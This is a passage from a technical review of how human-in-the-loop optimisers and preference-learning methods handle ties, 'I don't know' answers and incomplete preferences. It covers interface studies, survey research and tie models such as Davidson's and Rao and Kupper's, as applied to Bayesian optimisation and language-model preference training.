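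Of the three workarounds, dropping the answer is probably the least harmful for "I cannot rank these". An even split treats the answer as strong evidence that the summaries are equally good, which the person did not say. A Gaussian process gives similar settings similar utilities, so the mistake would also affect summaries made with nearby settings.

### The case for discarding

Dropping these answers is simple and avoids guessing what people meant by them. If the data don't show why people did not choose, any update based on their answers will be wrong for some of them. If such answers are also rare, as "don't know" was in the gambles that Nielsen and Rigotti studied, dropping them loses little information.

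It also keeps the model easy to fit. To fit the model, a program adjusts the utilities to minimise a loss, which is larger when the person's answers are less probable under the model. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss for each answer is convex in the difference between the utilities, so a program that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Adding the usual prior keeps the loss convex.

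Drago and colleagues proved that the loss of a model with two or more hidden utilities is not convex if "incomparable" is a possible answer and the model behaves sensibly. They count a model as sensible if an option that is far ahead on everything probably wins, "equal" is the most probable answer when the options match on everything, and "incomparable" is the most probable when each option is far ahead on something. For example, if one summary is much briefer and another is much more faithful, "incomparable" is likely, and it is just as likely if the summaries swap places. It should be unlikely in between, where the two match on both qualities. The loss for this answer therefore has two low regions with a ridge between them, and an optimiser may settle on the wrong side. This matters less for neural networks, whose losses already have many low regions.

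The best experimental support for discarding these answers comes from rankings of language models. On websites such as Chatbot Arena, a user sends a question to two anonymous models and picks the better response or declares a draw. The site uses the results to rate each model. After a draw, the two models' ratings move closer together. In the Elo system from chess, a model rated 100 points below its opponent has an expected score of 0.36, while a draw counts as 0.5. If the system changes ratings by 10 times the difference between the actual and expected scores, the weaker model gains 1.4 points and the stronger one loses 1.4.

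Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They used about 160,000 battles from three datasets, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. For each of four rating systems, they went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each system twice, once updating the ratings after draws and once leaving them unchanged. In both runs, they predicted every result, including draws.

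Ignoring the draws made the predictions slightly better. The relative gains in accuracy were 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small, and the largest raised Elo's accuracy from 42.8% to 45.1% on battles about images. Removing the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from removing draws. The ratings also became better at predicting draws.

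The draws depended more on the question than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than usual for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. If two models can both name the capital of France, a draw gives little evidence of which is better at anything else. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly less common between the most unequal models.

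This is good evidence for ignoring draws when the aim is to rate models across many questions, but it applies less directly to a search for a design. An arena rates models, but its users compare single responses, and two equally good responses can come from unequal models. In a search, the options on the screen are usually the ones being ranked, so "equal" is direct evidence about them. The search most like an arena would be one that tunes a summariser on several articles. If one article is only three sentences long, almost any settings may produce a good summary, and a tie will then reflect the article more than the settings.

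Discarding answers also does more harm when people have little time. An arena can discard a third of its battles and still have tens of thousands, but a twenty-round session that discards a third of its answers has only about thirteen left. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ignoring ties makes a search less efficient for this reason. In simulations by Erarslan and colleagues, once 10–20% of answers were ties, a method that modelled ties did clearly better than methods that didn't.

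The arena study provides little evidence about unranked pairs. Its users could choose only the left response, the right response or a draw, so some draws may have come from people who could not weigh one quality against another. If many did, we might expect more draws on highly subjective questions, but these had fewer than average. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger opinions.

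## Designing the question and the permitted answers

An optimiser can learn about ties and unranked pairs only if its screen lets people report them. Its designer must decide how many options to show at a time, whether to ask for scores or a ranking, whether to allow ties, and whether to offer a separate "I don't know". *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces* (Nobarany, Oram and colleagues, 2012) classifies screens by whether they ask for absolute ratings or relative rankings, and by how much of a person's own earlier opinions they show. Ou and colleagues classified the screens of human-in-the-loop optimisers by the number of options and the type of answer, and tested six of them on 360 people.

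### Six screens

| Screen | Options per round | How people answer | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single slider | 1 | A position between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" | Not possible |
| Pair | 2 | "This is better" for one of the two | "They have the same quality" |
| Four sliders | 4 | A position for each option | Equal positions |
| Strict ranking | 4 | First to fourth place | Not possible |
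| Ranking with ties | 4 | First to fourth place | Options can share a place |
| Hybrid | 4 | A label for each option, from "excellent" to "terrible" | Options can share a label |

Every screen also had an "I don't know" answer and a button for ending the search when satisfied. Half of the participants worked on the news summaries described earlier. The other half adjusted the colours of photos to their own taste by changing the brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint. Each person used one screen for three articles or three photos, and 30 people tried each screen on each task. The researchers collected data from 635 people but excluded those who failed their quality checks, including anyone who spent less than three seconds on a round of summaries or less than one second on a round of photos.

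The optimiser varied with the screen. The two slider screens used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which treats each slider position as a score, and the pair screen used EUBO. For the two ranking screens and the hybrid, the researchers extended EUBO so that one Gaussian process estimated utilities from the rankings and another used those estimates to choose the next four options. All the optimisers beat random search on simulated problems, but a difference between sliders and rankings could still come from the optimiser. Comparisons among the two rankings and the hybrid don't have this problem because all three used the same optimiser.

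### One option, two or several

On both tasks, people who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than people who compared two. Ou and colleagues advise against the single slider for any search of this kind.

Showing four options instead of two makes each round slower but more informative. The study's estimates imply that a typical round took about 40 seconds with two summaries and 67 seconds with four. For photos, the times were about 7 and 22 seconds. A strict ranking of four options picks out one of 24 possible orders, so it can carry as much information as 4.6 choices between two options. At these speeds, ranking four summaries at a time could provide as much information per minute as 4.1 choices between two options, compared with 1.5 for pairs. The proportional advantage is smaller for photos, at about 13 against 8. These are upper limits, since people make mistakes and a program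 can often predict part of a ranking.

Ranking a list also loses less information when someone cannot judge an option. If she answers "I don't know" about a pair, the program gets no comparison from that round, but if she sets aside one option out of four, her ranking of the other three still gives three comparisons.

### Scores, rankings and the hybrid

Scores let the program compare options from different rounds, such as a summary a reader marked "good" in the third round and another she marked "excellent" in the seventh, provided her standards have not changed. Rankings avoid this problem, but they apply only within a round. If she ranks four summaries and then four new ones, her answers do not show how the best of the first four compares with the best of the second four. Repeating one summary in both rounds links the rankings, and EUBO does this by showing its current best option again.

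The hybrid is meant to combine these advantages, and the paper recommends it over the other screens with four options, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, the hybrid led to significantly higher learned utility than the pair screen and both rankings, for both photos and summaries. The paper's table agrees for photos. For summaries, it shows no significant difference between the hybrid and the strict ranking (p = 0.78) or the ranking with ties (p = 0.39), using the usual threshold of 0.05. It also shows the pair screen well ahead of the hybrid for summaries, by 0.229. In Ou's thesis, straight lines fitted to the same results give the pair screen and the hybrid the same average. The study therefore does not settle which of the two leads to higher learned utility.

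Learned utility is a doubtful measure of success because it is the optimiser's own estimate, on a scale with no natural zero. A higher value does not necessarily mean that people liked their results more. When participants rated their satisfaction out of 100, the hybrid scored about 65 for summaries, which was 9 points more than the four sliders but not significantly different from the pair screen or either ranking. For photos, the hybrid had no significant advantage over any of these screens.

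### Allowing ties

Ou and colleagues report the numbers of ties and "I don't know" answers as coefficients of a Poisson model, a standard model for counts. If the model uses the usual logarithmic scale, these coefficients imply the following figures for a typical participant working on one article.

| Screen | Tied pairs | Share of all pairs shown | Uses of "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
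| Pair | 1.8 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Four sliders | 3.0 | 7% | 0.24 |
| Strict ranking | Not possible | — | 1.10 |
| Ranking with ties | 3.2 | 7% | 0.18 |
| Hybrid | 7.0 | 17% | 0.15 |

The shares are rough because they also depend on the estimated number of rounds, about seven per article. Raw numbers of ties can mislead because four options make six pairs, so a round in which all four tie counts as six ties, whereas a round on the pair screen can add only one. As a share of the pairs shown, ties between summaries were most common on the pair screen. But for photos, the same calculation gives about 6% for the pair screen and 17% for the hybrid.

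On both tasks, the hybrid produced more ties than the ranking with ties, but some of them may not reflect indifference. Someone who labels two summaries "good" may still prefer one of them, and a small improvement to one might leave its label unchanged. A program that treats a shared label as a tie should therefore allow for a larger difference in utility than it would after the answer "equally good".

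The clearest result about "I don't know" comes from the two rankings, which differed only in whether they allowed ties. For summaries, people used "I don't know" about six times as often when they could not report ties (p < 0.001). Many of them were probably indifferent and chose it as the only way to avoid inventing an order. But some people who could not rank two summaries may have reported a tie when they could, which would produce the same result. For photos, people used "I don't know" about twice as often without ties, but this difference was not significant.

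To interpret "I don't know", a program must account for the other answers the screen offered. If the screen had no option for a tie, "I don't know" could easily mean "equal".

Allowing ties in the ranking made no significant difference to satisfaction, decision time or the number of rounds. This is weak evidence against ties, because the study tested only the answer buttons, and no group used an optimiser that modelled ties or "I don't know". On the hybrid screen, discarding ties lost about a sixth of the comparisons between summaries.

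### A separate "I don't know"

On the rankings and the hybrid, people said "I don't know" by dragging an option into a box. The box works if the person cannot judge that option at all, but it cannot accurately describe an incomplete preference. For example, the earlier reader who accepts every weight on brevity between 0.4 and 0.6 prefers summary C to the other three and A+ to A, but cannot rank B against A or A+.

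If she puts B in the box, the program does not record her preference for C over B. If she places B level with A+, she reports a tie she does not accept. Since A+ is above A, she also reports a preference for B over A that she does not have. The program could avoid both problems by letting her rank the options she can and then asking about the doubtful pairs one at a time.

Participants did not find the "I don't know" answer very helpful for expressing their feedback more precisely. Their average ratings of its helpfulness were mostly between 36 and 47 out of 100 on the screens with two or four options, and only 22 for the hybrid with photos.

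### Why a midpoint cannot mean both

Some designers avoid extra buttons by using a slider and treating its midpoint as "no preference". Suppose the slider runs from 0, for "the first is much better", to 100, for "the second is much better". An indifferent reader would choose 50 when comparing A and B. The reader who cannot rank B against either A or A+ might choose 50 for both pairs. If the program treats both answers as "equal", it has to give A and A+ the same utility, although she prefers A+.

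On a slider with one handle, a setting of 50 could mean that the user considers the options exactly tied or that she has no answer. Two handles would help, because she could report a narrow range around 50 for a tie and a wide one, such as 20 to 80, when she cannot say. The wide range still would not show whether she lacks facts or has an incomplete preference.

When a slider rates one option at a time, as in the study, the midpoint means that the option is of middling quality, not that two options are equal. Two summaries are tied if they get the same score, whether that score is 50 or 80. If someone who cannot judge a summary leaves the slider in the middle, the program treats the summary as mediocre.

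Survey respondents often choose a middle answer when they have no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked follow-up questions of people who had chosen the midpoint of an attitude scale. The vast majority had no opinion on the issue, and the paper calls their answers "face-saving don't knows". Counting these answers as "don't know" significantly changed the survey's results. The proportion may be different when people judge designs, where admitting to no opinion is less embarrassing, but a program cannot assume that a middle answer is a neutral judgement.

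Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between how often people put a slider at the midpoint and how often they ticked "I don't know" (p = 0.219). They take this as support for earlier work that treats the two answers alike. But a non-significant result does not show that the two rates are equal. By the study's Bayes factor, the data are only about 1.6 times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one, which is hardly any evidence that the rates are equal.

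Even if people chose the answers equally often, that would not show that the answers mean the same thing. To find out, the researchers would have to ask people why they chose each answer, or improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changes. Their own guidelines recommend separate controls for indifference and incomplete preferences, because people who do not know how to express an opinion may misuse the middle of a slider.

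### Who says "I don't know"

If "I don't know" often reflects ignorance, people who know more about a task should use it less. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) tested this with 60 people and a screen like the hybrid. Twenty people worked on summaries, 20 on photo colours and 20 on simplifying 3D models (using fewer polygons while keeping the object's appearance). The researchers divided each group by skill and work experience into novice, intermediate and experienced participants, with six or seven people at each level.

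Novices used "I don't know" significantly more than experienced participants for 3D models (p = 0.023). The difference was not significant for summaries (p = 0.081) or photos (p = 0.154), and for photos the experienced participants used the answer more. We would expect this pattern if novices lacked the knowledge to judge 3D models, which require technical skills that few people have. Most people can judge whether they like the colours of a photo.

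The evidence is thin, however. The reported statistics are consistent with an analysis that counts each person's three attempts at a task as independent, which would overstate the evidence from so few people. "Experienced" is also relative, because none of the participants who worked on 3D models had even a year of work experience in the field. Participants were not asked why they chose "I don't know", so the study cannot distinguish ignorance from incomplete preferences.

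Experienced participants reported more ties than novices when adjusting photos (p = 0.015), but not significantly more on the other tasks. They may have been better at recognising that two versions were equally good. Novices achieved about the same quality on most of the study's objective measures and were more satisfied with the results. A program should therefore not give less weight to all of a person's rankings just because they often say "I don't know".

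### Wordings for the four reasons

A person can answer "I don't know" for any of the four reasons for not choosing. They may not know which option is better, not know enough about the options, or not want to think about them. The wording for a tie on the pair screen, "They have the same quality", is also ambiguous, because someone can prefer one of two photos of the same quality. If the optimiser is meant to learn preferences, the button's wording should refer to preference instead of quality.

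The interface could offer four buttons for each pair: "I prefer the first", "I prefer the second", "I like them equally" and "I can't choose". Only the last would lead to another question, "What makes it hard to choose?"

| Reason | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Indifference | "I like them equally. A small improvement to either would decide it." |
| Incomplete preference | "I know enough about both, but each is better in its own way and I can't rank them." |
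| Ignorance | "I need to see or know something else first." |
| Lack of curiosity | "I'd rather not spend time on this comparison." |

The explanation in the first row could appear under the "I like them equally" button, and the other three rows would be the answers to the follow-up question. This question would appear only when someone cannot choose, so it would add little work to most sessions. Selecting "I need to see or know something else" could open the original article or list the differences between the summaries. "I'd rather not spend time on this" should be as easy to select as the others and not imply blame, or people will choose a more respectable reason.

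These wordings would need testing before use. A designer could show the same summary twice, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with gambles, and check that people say they like both equally. Hiding the article should make "I need to see or know something else" more common, and showing it again should reverse this. To check "I can't rank them", the designer could run the small-improvement test on a pair in which one summary is much shorter and the other much more faithful.

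### Does the button encourage people to skip the effort?

Survey researchers object to "don't know" buttons because people who have an opinion may choose them to avoid the effort of working out an answer. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined this with nine experiments in three household surveys. Less educated people were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more often when they could answer secretly. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

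The objection also applies to optimisers. People use them in private, and may press "I can't choose" because it is quicker than reading two summaries carefully. The 360-person study is of limited use for estimating this risk because the researchers excluded people who answered too quickly.

Newer evidence shows that leaving out a "don't know" button has drawbacks too. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans online about eight political issues. They offered "don't know" to a randomly chosen group, though anyone could skip a question. People who knew less about politics chose "don't know" more often. Among people who gave an opinion, those offered the option were more confident in their answers. We would expect this if people without the option sometimes guess.

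Offering a "don't know" option changed the estimates of public opinion only on some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. Elkjær and Wlezien also asked some questions again, adding the option for people who had not had it and removing it for those who had. One respondent complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid", because nothing had changed in the few pages between the two questions.

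Both sides may be right about different people. Some use "don't know" to avoid thinking, while others guess if the button is missing. Offering the button is probably more useful in an optimiser than in a survey. Someone who wants a good summary has a reason to make an effort, while someone paid to answer a political survey may not. Random guesses also do more harm in an optimiser, because it has at most a few dozen answers from one person and uses each of them to decide what to show next. In a survey of thousands of people, random guesses largely cancel out.

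One way to discourage people from skipping comparisons without forcing them to choose is to ask a follow-up question, such as "If you had to pick, which way would you lean?" The program should record the lean separately from an ordinary preference, and let the person say that she does not lean either way. A lean may be a weak preference that she did not think worth reporting, or just an arbitrary click, so it should count for less than an ordinary preference.

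A small deterrent to choosing "I can't choose" can also help. Gerasimou charged people 30p to put off a choice. An optimiser can instead keep all the buttons inactive for the few seconds that reading takes, so that "I can't choose" is no faster than an answer. The follow-up question is also a small deterrent. If the deterrent is too strong, people will click on an option to avoid it, and the screen will in effect become a forced choice.

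The program can also test for an unreported preference by showing the pair again. After "I can't choose", it could wait several rounds, ask for a forced choice between the same two options, and later ask once more with their positions swapped. Someone choosing at random would pick the same option both times in 50% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose utilities for the two options differ by 3 would do so in 91% of cases, but someone whose utilities differ by 1 would do so in only 61%. Two forced choices can therefore reveal a strong preference that someone did not bother to report, but they provide little evidence of a weak one. People may also remember their first click and repeat it to be consistent.

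A session of twenty rounds has room for only two or three such tests. The program can best use them to decide how to treat the participant's later answers. If she usually makes the same choice when forced, the program can ask which way she leans whenever she presses "I can't choose". If her forced choices vary, it should accept that answer and move on.

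## Modelling the answer "equal"

To learn from the answer "equal", an optimiser needs a likelihood with three outcomes: a win for one option, a win for the other, and a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula covers only the wins. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by adding a threshold for the perceived difference between the options, below which people report a tie. In 1970 Roger Davidson instead gave the tie its own weight.

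Both models are easier to write with strengths instead of utilities. An option's strength is s(A) = exp(u(A)), which turns the Bradley–Terry formula into s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]. If A's utility is 0.69 higher than B's, A is twice as strong.

### Davidson's tie weight

Davidson's three probabilities are proportional to these weights:

- A wins: s(A)
- B wins: s(B)
- tie: δ × √(s(A) × s(B))

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and δ sets how common ties are. If δ is 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the model's main properties. Two equally strong options tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), so they tie half the time when δ = 2. Ties become rarer as the strengths become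 more unequal.

In the earlier pair of summaries, 12 answers favoured the first, 8 favoured the second and 80 were "equal". The strengths must be in the ratio 12 to 8, so the difference in utility is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The tie weight is 80 / √(12 × 8), or about 8.2. With that weight, two summaries of equal utility would tie 80% of the time.

Davidson's model gives the same estimate as dropping the ties, 0.41, even though it uses them. Fitting it requires each option's score, which is its wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. Splitting the ties evenly uses the same scores (52 against 48) but ignores the total, which is why it gave a difference of only 0.08. Davidson's model explains the near-even scores by people's readiness to call options equal.

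Firth and colleagues extend the model to screens with several options, where a person may name joint winners. A joint win by t options has a weight of δₜ times the geometric mean of their strengths, with a separate δₜ for each size of tie. Three options give seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. If every group of three is shown equally often, the fitted strengths rank the options in the same order as a league table that gives 6 points for an outright win, 3 for a two-way tie and 2 for a three-way tie.

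### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper started from perception. They observed that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" when a difference is too small for them to detect. In their model, a person perceives the difference in utility with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold t. Otherwise she reports a tie. With θ = exp(t), the probabilities are

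P(A wins) = s(A) / [s(A) + θ × s(B)]

P(B wins) = s(B) / [s(B) + θ × s(A)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × s(A) × s(B) / ([s(A) + θ × s(B)] × [s(B) + θ × s(A)]).

The formula for a win is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold t subtracted from the winner's lead. If θ is 1, the threshold is zero and ties have probability zero. Two equal options tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), so they tie half the time when θ is 3.

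Suppose A is twice as strong as B and θ is 2. Then A wins 2 / (2 + 2) = 50% of the time, B wins 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the time, and the remaining 30% of answers are ties.

### Dropping ties under each model

If people answer as Davidson's model describes, a program can drop the ties and still estimate the odds of a win correctly. The tie weight appears in the denominator of both win probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains that Davidson designed the model this way to satisfy Duncan Luce's principle that the odds between two options should equal the ratio of their strengths.

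But a program that uses only the wins loses the tie rate, which is some evidence of how far apart the options are. If two equal summaries tie 80% of the time, a pair that ties only 50% of the time must differ in utility by about 4.2. Without the ties, the program has to estimate that difference from the wins alone.

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties also exaggerates differences in utility. In the example with strengths of 2 and 1, A wins 50 of every 70 answers that name a winner, or 71%, compared with 67% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The weaker option loses more from the threshold because it needs a larger error in its favour to win. The exaggeration grows as ties become more common, but the estimated difference is never more than twice the true one.

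Both models can reproduce the 12, 8 and 80 answers exactly, and the table compares what they infer.

| | Davidson | Rao and Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in utility | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Tie parameter | δ = 8.2 | θ = 9.2 |
| Ties between two equal summaries | 80% | 80% |
| Ties when the better summary wins 60% of answers | 40% | 39% |
| First summary's share under forced choice | 60% | 56% |

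The models make almost the same predictions about other pairs on the same screen, but different predictions about what people would do without the "equal" button. Davidson's model predicts that the 80 would split in the same proportion as the 20 who named a winner. Rao and Kupper's predicts a more even split, because most of the 80 saw little difference. A designer could test this by showing the pair on both kinds of screen, but would need about 2,000 answers from each screen for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 56%.

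### Ties that do not chain together

A threshold produces the same pattern of ties as the earlier row of coffee cups. Suppose three summaries are equally faithful and have 100, 108 and 116 words. A reader prefers shorter summaries but doesn't notice a difference of 10 words or fewer. She calls the first equal to the second and the second equal to the third, but prefers the first to the third.

Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect a just-noticeable difference. In 1956 Luce described the pattern of preferences it produces, which he called a semiorder. Each option has a number, and a person prefers one option to another only if its number exceeds the other's by more than a fixed threshold. Preference is transitive in a semiorder, but "equal" is not. Rao and Kupper's model is a semiorder with random error added. Some of the intransitive answers that Messerli and Reuter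 found could come from such a threshold.

This complicates the small-improvement test. The reader of the earlier summaries prefers A+ to A but ranks B against neither. A semiorder can produce these answers if B's number lies halfway between those of A and A+ and the threshold is slightly more than half the gap. Her preferences could therefore be complete even though she can't notice small differences.

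A second improvement can rule this out. Suppose there is another summary halfway between A and A+, with 7.5 marks for brevity and 3 for faithfulness. She prefers it to A and prefers A+ to it, but still cannot rank B against any of the three. Each of the two steps must be larger than the threshold, so A and A+ are more than two thresholds apart, and B cannot be within one threshold of both. No semiorder fits her answers, so incomplete preference is a better explanation, unless her answers are just errors.

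Intransitive ties also complicate rankings. If a person ranks four options and ties some with their neighbours, a threshold model does not determine how the first and last options compare. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allow ties only when the person picks a single best option, and leave rankings with ties to later work.

### Early tests in optimisation

Most tests of tie models in optimisation use simulated people. Researchers take a function with a known maximum or minimum, treat its values as a person's utilities, and write a rule that turns differences in value into answers. They can then measure the search's regret, which is how far the recommended design falls short of the best possible one. They can't measure regret this way with real people, because nobody knows the best possible design.

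*Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* combined Rao and Kupper's model with a Gaussian process in the software package PrefOpt. It was intended for tuning a driverless car's motion planner, with a passenger comparing two rides and saying which was more comfortable or that they were equivalent. The simulated passenger reported a tie whenever two values differed by no more than a set tolerance, either 0.001 or 0.1. Over ten repeats at each tolerance, the search did better than random search and a rule that only explored the most uncertain settings. However, all three methods accepted ties, so the comparison does not show how much allowing them helped.

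The follow-up paper, *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, varied the tolerance from 0.00001 to 1 on one test function, with 20 simulated runs. Searches with tolerances below 0.1 kept improving, and those with larger tolerances stalled. The smallest tolerance was not consistently the best. The stalling probably occurred partly because a new design replaced the current best only if it won outright, so an improvement smaller than the tolerance did not count. The program's fixed θ of 1.1 probably contributed too, because it implies that even two equal options tie only 5% of the time, while a simulated person with a large tolerance ties far more often.

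The same paper describes an informal trial in which real users chose colours for a fractal image and could answer that two versions were "roughly equal". It reports the users' complaints but not how well the search worked. One user admitted to making choices "to try and direct the system in a certain way" instead of picking the more attractive image, a behaviour that no tie model accounts for.

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly whether modelling ties helps. For two options, their likelihood is Rao and Kupper's. They set the simulated person's threshold t to 2, which makes two equally good options tie 76% of the time under the model. One version of the optimiser used the tie model and learned the threshold from the answers. The other chose questions the same way but converted each tie into a win for an option picked at random. On three test functions, with one, two and three settings,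 the version with the tie model had lower regret.

This is useful evidence against random tie-breaking, though it comes from only five repeats per function. It does not show that a tie model is better than dropping ties, because random winners give the optimiser false information, which dropping ties avoids. Nguyen and colleagues also compared their optimiser with two older methods that were always told which option was truly better, however close the two were. Their optimiser still did better on simulated functions and on two datasets, one of which used answers simulated from the average of 5,000 people's sushi ratings. But the methods also chose their questions differently, so the tie model may not be the reason.

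### Learning the threshold during the search

Erarslan and colleagues designed Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization for cases where making each design is expensive. The person compares every new design with the one just before it, so each round needs only one new design. The likelihood works like Rao and Kupper's, but with errors from the normal distribution. If Δ is the new design's lead in utility, γ is the threshold and σ is the size of the error in judging each design, then

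P(new design wins) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 × σ))

P(previous design wins) = Φ((−Δ − γ) / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The remaining probability goes to a tie. The program fixes σ, since only the ratios between the utilities, the threshold and the error affect the answers. It learns γ along with the utilities.

The main test used seven functions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a simulated person whose threshold was 0.04. The researchers ran each search 30 times, for 30 rounds each time. EUBO, the comparison-based optimiser that Ou and colleagues also used, cannot take a tie as an answer, so the researchers gave it a randomly chosen winner whenever the simulated person could not tell two designs apart. They also ran their own method with the threshold fixed at zero. The table gives the average regret, and its second column shows how often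 two randomly chosen designs would tie.

| Function | Expected ties | EUBO | Threshold fixed at zero | Learned threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
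| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Learning the threshold gave the lowest average regret on all seven functions, and the advantage was statistically significant on all but Cross-Tray. It also gave the program a more accurate model of the person's overall preferences. The share of random pairs that the program ranked correctly was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with a threshold of zero.

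The benefit of learning the threshold depends on how common ties are. When the simulated person never tied, EUBO had the lowest regret. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that 15% of random pairs tied, EUBO still did slightly better on two functions (0.018 against 0.020 on Branin, and 0.006 against 0.008 on six-hump). At 30%, the learned threshold gave lower regret on all seven functions. The advantage disappeared again on Levy13 when 94% of comparisons were ties, because hardly any answers showed which way to move.

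A tie model in the likelihood is not enough on its own. Erarslan and colleagues kept their tie model but replaced their rule for choosing the next design with a standard rule that adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated utility. They tried two versions of the standard rule, and regret on Branin rose from 0.020 to 0.047 with one and 0.039 with the other. Neither version beat EUBO on any of the three functions in this test, even though EUBO was learning from random winners.

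All these simulations favour the threshold model because the simulated people answered "equal" for exactly the reason the model assumes. The researchers varied the size and type of random error, and their method kept its advantage. But they did not simulate people who became more sensitive during the session or pressed "equal" out of boredom.

Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method with three real operators of a food extruder, a machine that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute. The operators wanted the best combination of temperature, water feed and screw speed for a mixture of pea and hemp protein. Each judged 15 prepared samples and then 15 that the optimiser had proposed, comparing each sample with the one before. Each operator reported a tie in two to four comparisons, or roughly 7–14%. All three were satisfied with the final product. Each made one to four further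 attempts of their own, and none found settings they preferred.

The trial shows that the method is practical, but it had no control group, so an optimiser without a tie model might have satisfied the operators equally well. The learned thresholds (0.02, 0.04 and 0.05) are also rough estimates because there were so few ties.

### Ties in training language models

Training data for language models can contain many more ties than a design session, so researchers can test tie models on a larger scale. Direct preference optimisation normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* replaced it with Davidson's model in one version and Rao and Kupper's in another. Training increases the winner's lead in the language model's implicit utility, or pushes the difference towards zero if the pair is tied. Both versions assume that equally good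 responses tie half the time, which means a δ of 2 in Davidson's model and a θ of 3 in Rao and Kupper's.

The researchers tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, the researchers trained a model on all the pairs, then treated the pair for each text with the smallest difference implied by the model as tied.

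Adding tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner, made the results worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. With either tie model, adding tied pairs left the best performance about the same as with clear pairs alone, but training reached it with a smaller change to the original model. A smaller change is often desirable because large changes can damage other abilities.

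The clearest benefit was in recognising ties. The researchers used the trained translation models to classify new pairs as clear or tied, using equal numbers of each. The table shows the percentage classified correctly at the best-performing setting.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear pairs only, Rao and Kupper's rule | 87% | 33% | 60% |
| With ties, Rao and Kupper's model | 75% | 72% | 73% |
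| Clear pairs only, Davidson's rule | 84% | 46% | 65% |
| With ties, Davidson's model | 80% | 68% | 74% |

A model trained only on clear pairs often assigned very different utilities to two translations of nearly equal quality, because discarding ties had left it with no examples of small differences. For tied pairs, the differences in utility had a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 after training with Rao and Kupper's model. An optimiser that discards ties could also overestimate small differences, although a Gaussian process reduces this risk by giving similar designs similar utilities.

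These experiments used ties constructed from scores and a trained model, rather than "equal" answers from people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a Bradley–Terry model with ties to reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. It analysed how leaving ties out distorts the measured strength of preferences, and proposed a correction. It too left datasets with human-labelled ties to future work.

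*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that handles ties without a third outcome. It arranges several responses to the same prompt in layers, with better responses in higher layers. The model learns from comparisons between layers but not within one, so tied responses don't need an arbitrary order. The paper reports better results on reasoning and programming tasks than with separate pairs or full rankings. But tied and incomparable responses go into the same kind of layer, and neither answer adds anything to the training loss. The method therefore only avoids forcing tied responses apart, whereas Davidson's model would pull them together.

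### Choosing a model and checking its threshold

The choice between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's probably matters little for a screen that shows two options and always has an "equal" button. The versions of direct preference optimisation based on them performed about equally well, and the two models make similar predictions about any one pair. Rao and Kupper's is more natural when people answer "equal" because they cannot see a difference, as with two almost identical photos. Davidson's is easier to extend to joint winners and to rankings with shared places. It also suits a project that combines new answers with old data from which ties were removed, because the odds of one option beating the other are the same with or without the ties.

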